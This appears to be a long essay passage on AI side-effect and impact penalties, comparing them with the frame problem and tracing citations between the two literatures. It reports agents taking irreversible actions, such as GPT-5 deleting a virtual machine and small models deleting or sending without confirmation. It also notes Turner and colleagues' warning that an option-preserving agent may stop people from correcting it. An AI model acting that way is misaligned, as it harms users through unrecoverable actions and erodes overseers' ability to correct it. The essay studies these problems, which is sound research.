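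On true-or-false questions about the same kind of effects, GPT-4o averaged 57% to 81% and o1-preview 71% to 86%, depending on the number of actions. The models could therefore recognize some indirect effects that they had not listed. Each condition had only a few questions, and both models date from 2024. The models also had trouble with inertia, since on the version without added derived facts, their accuracy on facts that no action could change fell as the action sequences grew longer.

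#### A deleted machine and a broken app

In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a simulated software company with more than 18,000 tools, most of them for Microsoft's cloud platform Azure. During the Azure tasks, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion. The researchers mention this as a warning but do not measure how often such mistakes happen.

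In another of their tasks, the agents clearly missed a ramification. A web app used a secret key to reach its database, and the agents had to forbid key access and switch everything that depended on it to role-based access. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both disabled the keys and removed the stored secrets from the app, but neither rewrote the app's code to use roles, so the app stopped working. Whether the app works is a derived fact because it depends on both the database settings and the code.

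GPT-5 recommended updating the code in its closing summary, so it evidently had the information needed to predict the failure but did not use it before finishing. A more complete model of the world would therefore not have been enough. Each of the six models tested completed at most one of the seven harder Azure tasks, and they often did not check whether the system worked after their changes. Stronger models have since replaced them.

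#### Tools that declare their effects

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a test world in which every tool declares its effects in advance. Each tool is one of four types, depending on whether it only computes, reads, writes something the agent can later correct, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. Each tool also has a "footprint", a list of the resources it reads and writes, much like the "modifies" clause in Dafny. A program can then replay an agent's actions and check, for example, that the user confirmed every irreversible one.

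On one set of test tasks, a small open model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times. Training raised its success rate on those tasks from 53% to 99%, and it learned to ask before using the tools it had trained on. It asked much less often with unfamiliar tools, apparently because it had learned the names of the dangerous tools instead of what makes a tool dangerous. Adding the declared effects to the tool descriptions helped only slightly. These results are for small models, so they do not show how the strongest agents would respond to the same declarations.

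A footprint also covers only what the tool directly affects. The footprint of a tool for changing database settings would include the database but not the web app that stopped working. The app depended on those settings because of how one company had connected its systems, and the tool's maker could not have known that.

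## Why presume that things should stay as they are

A robot may foresee that pulling the rug will break the vase, but the law of inertia gives it no reason not to pull. People trust the law because most actions leave most things unchanged, which has no bearing on whether change is bad. In a ransacked room, an overturned drawer stays overturned until somebody picks it up, as the law predicts, but nobody would want a cleaning robot to leave it there. An ice sculpture is an exception to the law because it melts on its own, yet its owner may want to keep it whole.

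The arguments for the belief and for the demand have the same shape, but one of them has a gap:

| | Belief | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| General premise | Most actions leave most things unchanged. | ? |
| This case | Nothing suggests that this action changes the vase. | Nobody has asked for the vase to change. |
| Conclusion | The vase is probably still whole. | The robot should leave the vase whole. |

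Concluding that things should stay as they are from the assumption that they do so by default requires a premise about value. One possible premise is that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of what they want. Another is that an agent should keep its options open if it will learn its real objective only later.

### A room that somebody has arranged

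Shah and colleagues observe that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for some time. If a vase is intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. They think this also makes inaction an appealing baseline, since acting is more likely than doing nothing to spoil a state that suits people. Lindner and colleagues likewise describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of how people want an agent to treat its surroundings.

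*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a goal that people can reach by a paved path or by crossing a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have avoided it, and a robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw anyone choose. Inertia explains why a carpet stays clean when nobody walks on it, but it doesn't explain why people avoided this one.

The strength of such evidence depends on how easily the change could have happened. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which would break the vase. If she chose by tossing a coin, the vase would survive all ten crossings about once in a thousand times. If she cared enough about the vase to take the safe route 95% of the time, it would survive about 60% of the time. An intact vase is therefore about 600 times as likely if she cared this much as if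 she tossed a coin. A vase in a corner that neither route passes would survive in both cases, so its survival is not evidence that she cares about it.

#### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot observes a single state, s₀, and assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps, starting from an earlier state s₋T. It knows the transition function and the features f(s), and it has to find the weights θ in Alice's reward, θᵀf(s). The procedure is:

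1. Guess some weights θ.
2. Work out how Alice would act if she had them. The model gives action a in state s the probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Q measures how well she can expect to do after taking a, and V makes the probabilities add up to 1. Alice then acts almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better.
3. For each history that leads from s₋T to s₀, multiply the probabilities of Alice's actions and of the transitions that followed. The sum over all these histories is p(s₀ | θ), the probability that the room would look as it does.
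4. Adjust θ to increase ln p(s₀ | θ), and repeat from step 2. In a deterministic world, a history raises the weight of any feature that occurs in it more often than the current θ would predict, and lowers the weight of any that occurs less often. More probable histories have more influence.
5. Combine the result with the designer's reward: θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec.

In this formula λ multiplies the task reward, so a larger λ makes the robot less cautious, whereas a larger λ in an impact penalty makes it more cautious. The algorithm does not list the histories one by one, but it still has to go through every state, which limits it to small worlds.

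#### The vase, the train and the apples

The researchers compared RLSP with three other policies. One followed the specified reward alone. Another added to that reward a penalty for any difference between the current features and those of s₀, which amounts to a starting-state baseline. The third used relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The researchers tuned λ for every method that used it.

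| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | partly | partly | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

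In the first test, RLSP inferred that Alice disliked broken vases. It also inferred that she slightly liked carpets, but only because most routes to her door crossed one.

The toy train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. A logician who sees a moving train concludes that its position does not obey inertia and corrects the theory, whereas this agent made the position obey inertia by breaking the train. RLSP gave the train's position no weight because it did not help to explain s₀, and the RLSP agent walked around the train.

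In the apple test, the specified reward was zero everywhere. The basket was empty at s₋T and held two apples at s₀. RLSP inferred from this that Alice wanted apples in the basket, so it picked more. The change-penalizing agent did nothing, because no action could earn it a positive reward.

The battery test used the train that needs a new battery to keep running. The designer's reward covered the running train and the robot's position at the door in the easy version, but only the robot's position in the hard version. Both penalties counted replacing the battery as a side effect, so agents using them passed only the easy version, and only when the penalty was small. RLSP observed that the train was running and one of two batteries was gone. This fit either a desire for a working train or a dislike of having batteries around, so RLSP attributed both to Alice and kept the train running.

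In the last test, the vase stood far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. She would not have gone near it in any sensible history, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero and the robot walked through the vase. Both penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on evidence about Alice. Without Alice's starting point, RLSP had to include histories in which she began elsewhere and could have broken the vase, and the robot then avoided it.

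Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to show what their algorithm can and cannot do, so the number of successes is not a fair score. The tests show that the premise and the penalty can lead an agent to act differently. A penalty protects things even if Alice never needed to avoid damaging them, and RLSP can lead the agent to make changes that she would welcome.

#### What the present state cannot reveal

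RLSP also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, almost any reward could explain the little she did. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, since a vase that survived longer is stronger evidence that she avoided breaking it. But the robot gets worse at learning tasks, because it concludes that someone who picked only two apples in a hundred steps didn't want apples much.

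The inferred reward will usually favour keeping things as they are, which conflicts with almost any task. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's task, such as going to the black door, from the frame conditions she respects on the way, such as not breaking vases. If several people with different tasks use the same room, the preferences they share could be the frame conditions. Shah and colleagues do not test this.

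*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for hand-written features and a known transition function by training neural networks to simulate human actions backwards. The algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from one state of the robot performing it. This is good evidence that an agent can infer what somebody was doing from a single state, but weaker evidence that it can infer everything an owner wants left alone from the state of an ordinary room.

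Some things suit people although nobody arranged them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which RLSP would not learn to protect because humans did not put it there. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add that evolution gives a reason to expect the world to suit people, since humans evolved to want what the Earth already had. They also point out that people will keep improving the world if no agent interferes.

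They compare the value of letting the world develop without the agent to that of a course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences. In their grid world these are about 7.8 and 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from a good starting state and 3.7 from further human improvements. These sizes follow from their assumptions that the starting state is near the best one and that people move towards it. They acknowledge that the difference could be negative in a world where people tend to make things worse, but consider such cases contrived.

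A positive difference means only that the present state is better than an arbitrary rearrangement. Alice's room can be far better than a random heap of its contents, and moving the lamp closer to the chair can still improve it.

### Keeping options open for later instructions

The other possible reason is that leaving things as they are can keep options open. This can be true even if the present state isn't good. Suppose Alice will tell the robot tomorrow whether she wants a whole vase for flowers or broken pieces for a mosaic. A whole vase is useful either way because the robot can break it later, but a broken vase is useful only for the mosaic.

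Suppose granting her wish is worth 1, or 0.9 if the robot must first spend a step breaking the vase. If q is the probability that she wants flowers, keeping the vase is worth q + 0.9(1 − q), and breaking it now is worth 1 − q. Keeping the vase is better whenever q is above about 0.09, even if she will probably want the mosaic.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes this situation as a delayed specification game. A human knows the true reward function R, and the agent knows only a probability distribution D over the possible reward functions. At a random time t, the human reveals R completely, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. The problem is how the agent should act before t.

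Their first theorem splits the agent's expected return, scaled by (1 − γ), into two parts:

(1 − γ) · E[Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ)]

R̄ is the average of the reward functions in D, so the first part measures how well the agent does, judged by its best guess, while it waits. POWER(s) is the reward the agent could obtain starting from s if it knew the true function, averaged over D. It is on the same scale and excludes the reward for s itself. The agent should therefore balance doing well by its best guess against keeping its ability to pursue whatever objective it is eventually given.

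The theorem assumes that:

- the agent observes the whole state, and there are finitely many states and actions;
- reward depends only on the state, and the rewards in D are bounded;
- the human's message does not affect anything else in the world;
- the agent cannot learn about R before time t, and nothing it does changes when t comes.

A second theorem covers the case in which the message arrives with a fixed probability p at each step. The agent can then treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, and one version of its reward looks much like an impact penalty:

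R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) · E[V*(the state at step i after inaction) − V*(sᵢ)]

V* is the most reward the agent can obtain from a state once it knows R. The fraction p/(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of learning R at each step, replaces λ. It is 1 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so an agent that expects instructions soon should be more careful to keep its options open.

The baseline in this formula does not affect what the agent should do, because its value at each step is the same whatever the agent does. Subtracting it changes every policy's total equally. The theorem therefore justifies preserving abilities, but not the comparison with inaction. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive any existing penalty from the game and that choosing a baseline is still "more of an art than a science".

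Turner and colleagues tested an attainable-utility agent against one without a penalty in two small worlds, changing the objective after ten steps. In the world where a crate can get stuck in a corner, the penalized agent did better on 78% of 1,000 random objectives. In the world with a person walking back and forth, it did better on only 49%. They do not know why the results differ. One possibility is that bumping into a person harms the person without removing many of the agent's options, in which case preserving those options would do little to protect the person.

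When the new objective rewarded reaching the goal and penalized the side effect, the penalized agent scored 472 points more than the other agent in the crate world and 495 more in the world with the person. When the new objective was the exact opposite, the penalized agent scored 2 points less in the crate world and 20 less in the world with the person, so preserving options lowered its score only slightly even when the side effect was desirable.

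The argument carries a risk because it counts only the agent's abilities. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent trying to keep its options open may stop people from correcting it. The game excludes this by assuming that nothing can delay the message, but a real agent might be able to delay it.

### Is this a bias toward the status quo?

People often prefer an existing arrangement just because it exists. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect this while discussing technology for enhancing human intelligence. Under their test, anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad has to explain why its present value should be so good. In a passage quoted on LessWrong's *reversal test* page, they reason that very few of the many values a quantity can take are better than all their neighbours. According to the EA Forum, the test applies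 to any departure from the status quo along a continuous scale.

A penalty on any change in temperature applies equally to warming and cooling a room that is at 18 degrees, so it fails this test unless someone can defend it. The premise from Shah and colleagues provides a defence if Alice set the thermostat herself, but not if the room is a cellar whose temperature nobody has thought about.

Uncertainty is another reason to leave things as they are. Suppose the loss from a wrong temperature is the square of the error in degrees, and the robot knows only that Alice's favourite is either 16 or 20, with equal chances. Leaving the room at 18 gives a loss of 4 in either case. Changing it to 20 gives a loss of 0 or 16, an average of 8, and so does changing it to 16. Eighteen degrees is certainly not the best temperature, but either change is worse on average. This argument fails as soon as the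 robot has a clue about which way to change the temperature, for instance if Alice is shivering.

#### Harms already under way

Sometimes the present state is getting worse without the agent's help. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall even though nobody arranged for it to. In the discussion under *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a commenter suggested that an agent should act differently when the baseline is bad. The reply was that a baseline represents what happens by default, not what ought to happen, and that specifying what ought to happen usually needs human input. A designer therefore needs a separate reason to penalize departures from the baseline.

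The hard version of the battery test also involved a harm already under way, since the train was about to stop. RLSP prevented the stop because Alice had evidently replaced a battery before. But if she has left a roof leaking because she can't afford to fix it, an algorithm that overestimates her means will infer that she doesn't mind the leak. In a delayed specification game, the agent would repair the roof if most of the objectives in D favoured it. The difficulty then becomes choosing D, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard.

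#### Lost benefits and people who gain from change

A commenter in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* objects that an agent that avoids all side effects also avoids the good ones. Another commenter, on *towards a new impact measure*, an early post about attainable utility preservation, doubted that such an agent could do anything useful. In later grid-world experiments, those agents did complete their tasks when λ was low enough, which partly answers the second objection but not the first, about benefits that nobody requested.

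Naiff and Goel suggest blocking only actions that have a high impact and a low or very uncertain value. Their example is restraining a person who might commit a crime, which has a large impact and a debatable benefit. They compare the choice to investing, where people accept more risk only for a higher expected return. An agent following this rule could still capture carbon dioxide, provided it could estimate the benefit.

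The present also suits some people better than others. A building with steps at every entrance reflects the preferences of people who could climb them. People in wheelchairs would gain most from a ramp, but those who never got inside left no traces for RLSP to learn from. Treating shared preferences as frame conditions would not help, because the only preferences available are those of people who use the stairs. People can still order a ramp, but only if the agent takes orders from them.

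### When a good guess does worse than no guess

These objections all support letting the agent act on its own estimate of what people want. Research published in 2026 examines how badly this can go when a very capable agent's estimate is slightly wrong.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider an agent whose values may differ from people's in at most a fraction β of all possible states. If people regard no state as perfect and β is large enough to allow a single error, some set of values within this limit leads to the worst outcome. Their example is a railway junction with four possible settings. The agent values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The result proves that such a set of values exists, but it does not show that training is likely to produce it.

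*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a capable agent that maximizes an approximate reward with an uninformed policy, which is chosen without any knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world until nothing people value is left.

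Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's wishes the approximate reward must contain for the agent to reach a given level of safety. The minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the other is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If the safety level is 0.5, an arbitrary reward achieves at most about 0.01, and each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this, as Marklund and colleagues expect in complex environments.

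The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The paper's simple worked example assumes that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. This is close to the premise that the world already suits people, so the result depends on that premise and cannot independently support it.

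Another of their theorems favours moderation over complete inaction. However little information the designer provides, there is some approximate reward with which a sufficiently restrained agent does better than the best uninformed policy. Restraint here means keeping the agent's choice of policy close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies. An impact penalty instead limits changes to the world, so the theorem supports restraint in general but no particular penalty.

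### What overturns each default

Different discoveries defeat the belief that the vase is whole and the demand that the robot leave it whole.

| The robot learns that | Belief | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| a cat has knocked the vase over | withdrawn | nothing left to protect, but other vases still count |
| the vase has stood in a draught for a month | weaker | unchanged |
| Alice says the robot may break it | unchanged | lifted |
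| a child is trapped behind it | unchanged | outweighed |

Evidence about the vase can defeat the belief that it has stayed as it was, but only evidence about what people want can defeat the demand that it should. If the robot finds out that a previous tenant left the vase behind and Alice has always disliked it, her careful walking is no longer a good reason to think she wants it preserved. In a delayed specification game, once the human reveals the true objective, the agent has no further reason to keep its options open beyond what that objective requires.

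Permission also differs from a stronger reason. If Alice permits the robot to break the vase, it owes her nothing for doing so. If the robot breaks the vase to reach the child, the demand still has some weight, so the robot should spare the vase if it can reach the child another way, and should not break a second vase for convenience. An impact penalty does not distinguish these cases, since any large enough reward outweighs it.

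Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, especially when the task and the penalty conflict. Shah and colleagues similarly propose that the robot tell Alice when her apparent preferences conflict with her instructions. Asking would let Alice lift the demand herself, so the decision would no longer depend on the size of the reward. Asking is less useful when she cannot answer in time, as when the child needs help at once.

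## Is "precursor" the right word?

McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, more than forty years before anyone proposed penalizing an AI for its impact. The logical work therefore came first, but calling it a precursor usually implies more than that. The word could stand for any of these claims:

- Research on inertia led people to propose impact penalties.
- Research on inertia supplied terms or methods that people later used to deal with side effects.
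- People proposed impact penalties for other reasons, and then noticed a likeness to the frame problem.

Similarity alone doesn't show that the law of inertia was a precursor of side-effect penalties, because two groups of researchers facing endless lists of unstated facts could easily arrive at similar ideas independently. Citations and acknowledgments are better evidence of influence.

### What the papers cite

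The table covers two early papers on impact penalties and two versions of the later work on planning. The earlier version is Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (2021).

| Work | Cites McCarthy and Hayes | Cites Weld and Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | no | no |
| Amodei and colleagues | in a footnote | in a list of related efforts |
| Klassen and McIlraith | in the introduction | no |
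| Klassen and colleagues | no | no |

If research on inertia had led to impact penalties, we would most expect to see its influence in the earliest proposals. Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, released in 2017 but dated 2015 on its title page, has only thirteen references. They include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and papers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro on the dangers of advanced AI. The reference closest to the literature on inertia is Nelson Goodman's book on induction, the source of "grue".

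Armstrong and Levinstein start from goals, such as making paperclips, that become dangerous if a powerful enough AI pursues them. One remedy is to add clauses to the goal, such as "and don't kill anyone, or inadvertently cause their deaths", but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. They proposed low impact to avoid writing this list. McCarthy and Hayes had the same kind of trouble with frame axioms, but Armstrong and Levinstein came to it from concern about superintelligence.

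Amodei and colleagues cite both older works. Their footnote describes the frame problem as an obstacle to efficient specification. They cite Weld and Etzioni only near the end, among earlier calls for safety research, and remark that the paper focuses mainly on classical planning. They credit the idea of low impact itself to an informal post that Armstrong wrote in 2012. The methods they suggest for limiting side effects come from control theory, information theory and machine learning. Their 170 references include the paper that posed the frame problem but nothing by Reiter, Lifschitz or Shoham, who made the best-known attempts to solve it.

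#### What a documented influence looks like

The papers on impact penalties do record influences on one another. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) present relative reachability as a replacement for earlier methods that only kept the starting state reachable. They also say that attainable utility builds on the first version of relative reachability, and they credit Turner and colleagues with the stepwise baseline, which they adopt in a modified form. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, cites Armstrong and Levinstein as well as Amodei and colleagues.

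In each of these cases, a reader can identify the borrowed part and see what the borrowers did with it. But deleting the sentence about the frame problem from the 2018 paper would not affect any later step of the argument.

It may not be a separate observation. In their acknowledgements, Amodei and colleagues thank Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg for detailed feedback. These are three of the 2018 paper's five authors, so they had probably seen the footnote, or at least discussed its section.

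Krakovna and colleagues made the comparison more explicit in 2020. They wrote that the frame problem is the challenge of specifying everything an action does not change, and that the side-effects problem poses "the same challenge" for everything the agent should not affect. That is a fair description of what the two problems share, but their solution, a reward for remaining able to do future tasks, does not obviously draw on frame axioms, circumscription or defaults.

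### The sources of Weld and Etzioni

Weld and Etzioni themselves use the word "precursor" for earlier work related to the two constraints in their planner, dont-disturb and restore. They find precursors of dont-disturb in discussions of "goal conflict" by Wilensky and, at greater length, in Luria's 1988 doctoral thesis. They find a precursor of restore in a 1992 analysis by Hammond, Converse and Grass of how agents keep their surroundings stable, which briefly mentions "clean up plans". Weld and Etzioni say they added precise definitions, a way to build the constraints into ordinary planners, and an analysis of the computation required.

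A precursor in this sense is an earlier, less exact version of the same requirement. The law of inertia is not a precursor of impact penalties, because it requires nothing of an agent. Weld and Etzioni's own constraints are a much better candidate.

The mechanism behind their planner also came from planning research. A planner that does not build its plan strictly in order has to check that a new step will not undo something another step needs. For example, if the robot needs a key at the door, putting the key down on the way threatens the plan. Planners had checked for such threats since the 1970s. Weld and Etzioni applied the check to conditions the user wanted preserved, whether or not the plan needed them.

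#### Contact with research on inertia

Weld and Etzioni knew some of the research on inertia. They cite Shoham's 1988 book on reasoning about change as a source of a logic in which an agent could prove an action harmless before taking it. They found this elegant but rejected it because the proofs would take too much computation. They also mention the ramification problem, which their assumptions exclude.

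Weld and Etzioni's acknowledgements include Steve Hanks, who had devised the Yale shooting problem with McDermott. This is the closest thing on record to a personal link between research on inertia and early work on agents that avoid unrequested changes. But they thank him, along with four other people, only for "helpful discussions", and the papers by Hanks that they cite are about planning with utilities. They do not cite McCarthy and Hayes.

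Even a stronger link would show an influence only on Weld and Etzioni's constraints. For that influence to extend to impact penalties, Weld and Etzioni would also have to have influenced the researchers who proposed the penalties, and there is little evidence that they did. Armstrong and Levinstein do not cite Weld and Etzioni, and Amodei and colleagues mention them, but not in the discussion of side effects.

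Planning researchers also overlooked Weld and Etzioni. Klassen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that incomplete objectives seemed to be an overlooked topic in classical planning, although Weld and Etzioni had published on the subject at the same annual conference 28 years earlier. Both groups considered how to limit unrequested changes in the final state and saw that changes along the way could matter too. Their formulations differ, but the later one looks like a rediscovery within the same field.

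### Borrowed terms and a borrowed theorem

Borrowing is easier to establish than causation, because researchers usually cite what they borrow. Shah and colleagues took the name "frame properties" from the frame problem, by way of formal verification, and used it for what was missing from a reward. One of their aims was to infer these properties automatically. They adapted their algorithm not from that older literature but from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from that person's behaviour.

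Lindner and colleagues repeat the point two years later and credit it to Shah and colleagues, although Amodei and colleagues had connected the two problems in 2016. Lindner and colleagues divide a reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its environment, and relate the second part to the frame problem. In their account, one has to make "a prediction about what is supposed to change" and what is supposed to stay the same. The words "supposed to" make it unclear whether this is a prediction or a demand.

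#### Reiter's regression theorem

A more substantial debt appears in the planning work. Klassen and McIlraith wanted a robot to avoid spoiling plans that other agents might carry out after it had finished. To find out what such a plan needs, they use regression, which works backward from a goal through the plan's actions. If φ is a set of facts that must be true after action a, the facts that must be true before it are

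R(φ, a) = (φ − add list of a) ∪ preconditions of a,

provided that a deletes nothing in φ.

Suppose Alice plans to walk from the sofa to the vase and put flowers in it. Her goal is to have flowers in the vase. Her last action, putting them in, adds that fact, so regression through it leaves only the action's preconditions, which are that Alice is at the vase and the vase is whole. Walking adds "Alice is at the vase" and requires her to be at the sofa. Regression through the walk therefore leaves the conditions that Alice is at the sofa and the vase is whole.

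"The vase is whole" passes back through the walk unchanged because walking neither adds nor deletes it. This is the law of inertia applied in reverse. The robot now has the facts that Alice's plan depends on, and the planner makes them a soft goal, which it tries to satisfy but may give up. The soft goal's value is the probability that the next agent to act will be following that plan.

Klassen and McIlraith trace regression to Richard Waldinger in 1975, and they use a STRIPS version of a theorem by Reiter to show that it gives the right answer. In Reiter's logic, regression depends directly on his solution to the frame problem. To find out whether the vase will be broken after an action, a program replaces the statement that it will be broken with the right-hand side of the successor state axiom, which refers only to the situation before the action. Reiter's 1991 article presented both his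 solution and a result about regression.

So research on inertia contributed a component to a method of avoiding side effects. But that component only identifies which facts Alice's plan needs. The reason to preserve them comes from the assumption that the robot should not get in her way, and the probabilities come from whatever the designer knows about her.

### Two uses of minimization

Klassen and McIlraith also explain most fully how the two subjects are related. They place incomplete objectives in a series of problems that researchers on action had already faced, including the frame problem and the qualification problem. McCarthy illustrated the latter with a car that will not start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. They write that many of these problems required working out "how to fill in what was not stated" in a systematic and commonsense way, and that the solutions shared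 a notion of minimization. They see avoiding side effects as part of an "objective interpretation problem" that "at times" appeals to minimization too.

This suggests a closer connection than the shared word "minimize". If the problem is to interpret Alice's request, the robot could assume by default that she wants whatever she did not mention to stay as it is. Evidence about Alice could overturn this belief about her, just as evidence about the vase can overturn a belief based on inertia. Minimization would then select among possible meanings of her request, much as circumscription selects among possible histories.

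Klassen and McIlraith do not develop the idea this way. Their methods take the stated goal as given and choose among plans, for example by finding one whose final state differs as little as possible from the initial state. They call this a conservative stance for an agent that lacks definite information about which changes are bad. Their remark about interpretation is a promising way to connect the two subjects, but it doesn't describe how anyone arrived at impact penalties.

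Sheila McIlraith was one of Reiter's doctoral students, but she and Klassen say that their work was inspired by reinforcement-learning methods that reward an agent for preserving its own abilities. They cite Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues. Klassen and colleagues say the same in the 2022 version, adding that the inspiration was "at a high level". So the idea of avoiding side effects in this form passed from reinforcement learning to planning, where researchers combined it with older tools.

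### How independent was the rediscovery?

The case for independent rediscovery rests mainly on the early proposals, which give other reasons for wanting low impact and build on other methods. Later researchers who mention the frame problem seldom mention its solutions.

Missing citations are weak evidence, however, as the work of Klassen and colleagues shows. Their 2021 report discusses the frame problem in its introduction and cites McCarthy and Hayes. The 2022 paper, a later version of the same work, omits both the discussion and the citation. Anyone who read only the later version might conclude that Klassen and colleagues had never connected side effects with the frame problem. Armstrong and Levinstein might likewise have known about the frame problem and seen no need to mention it. It is a standard topic in both AI and philosophy, and people can absorb an idea without remembering where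 they met it.

"Independent" is also too strong if it means that everyone was unaware of the older problem. Armstrong wrote about reduced impact in 2012, before Amodei and colleagues noted the likeness in a 2016 footnote. Relative reachability and attainable utility, the best-known measures, came after the footnote. Their designers could have drawn on the logical work, but their papers credit other sources for the methods they used.

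AI researchers had rediscovered older work before, as they did with defeasible reasoning.

The published papers therefore best support the claim that people noticed the likeness after the idea of an impact penalty existed. They also support a limited claim of borrowing, for the term "frame properties" and for regression in planning. They do not support the claim that research on inertia led to impact penalties, although drafts, letters or the researchers' recollections could still reveal such an influence.

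"Precursor" is a reasonable word for the frame problem if it means an earlier case of the same difficulty in writing specifications. Applied to the law of inertia, it suggests that side-effect penalties descend from that law, which nobody has documented. The word fits Weld and Etzioni's constraints better, in the sense in which they used it, even though most of the papers in the table do not cite them.
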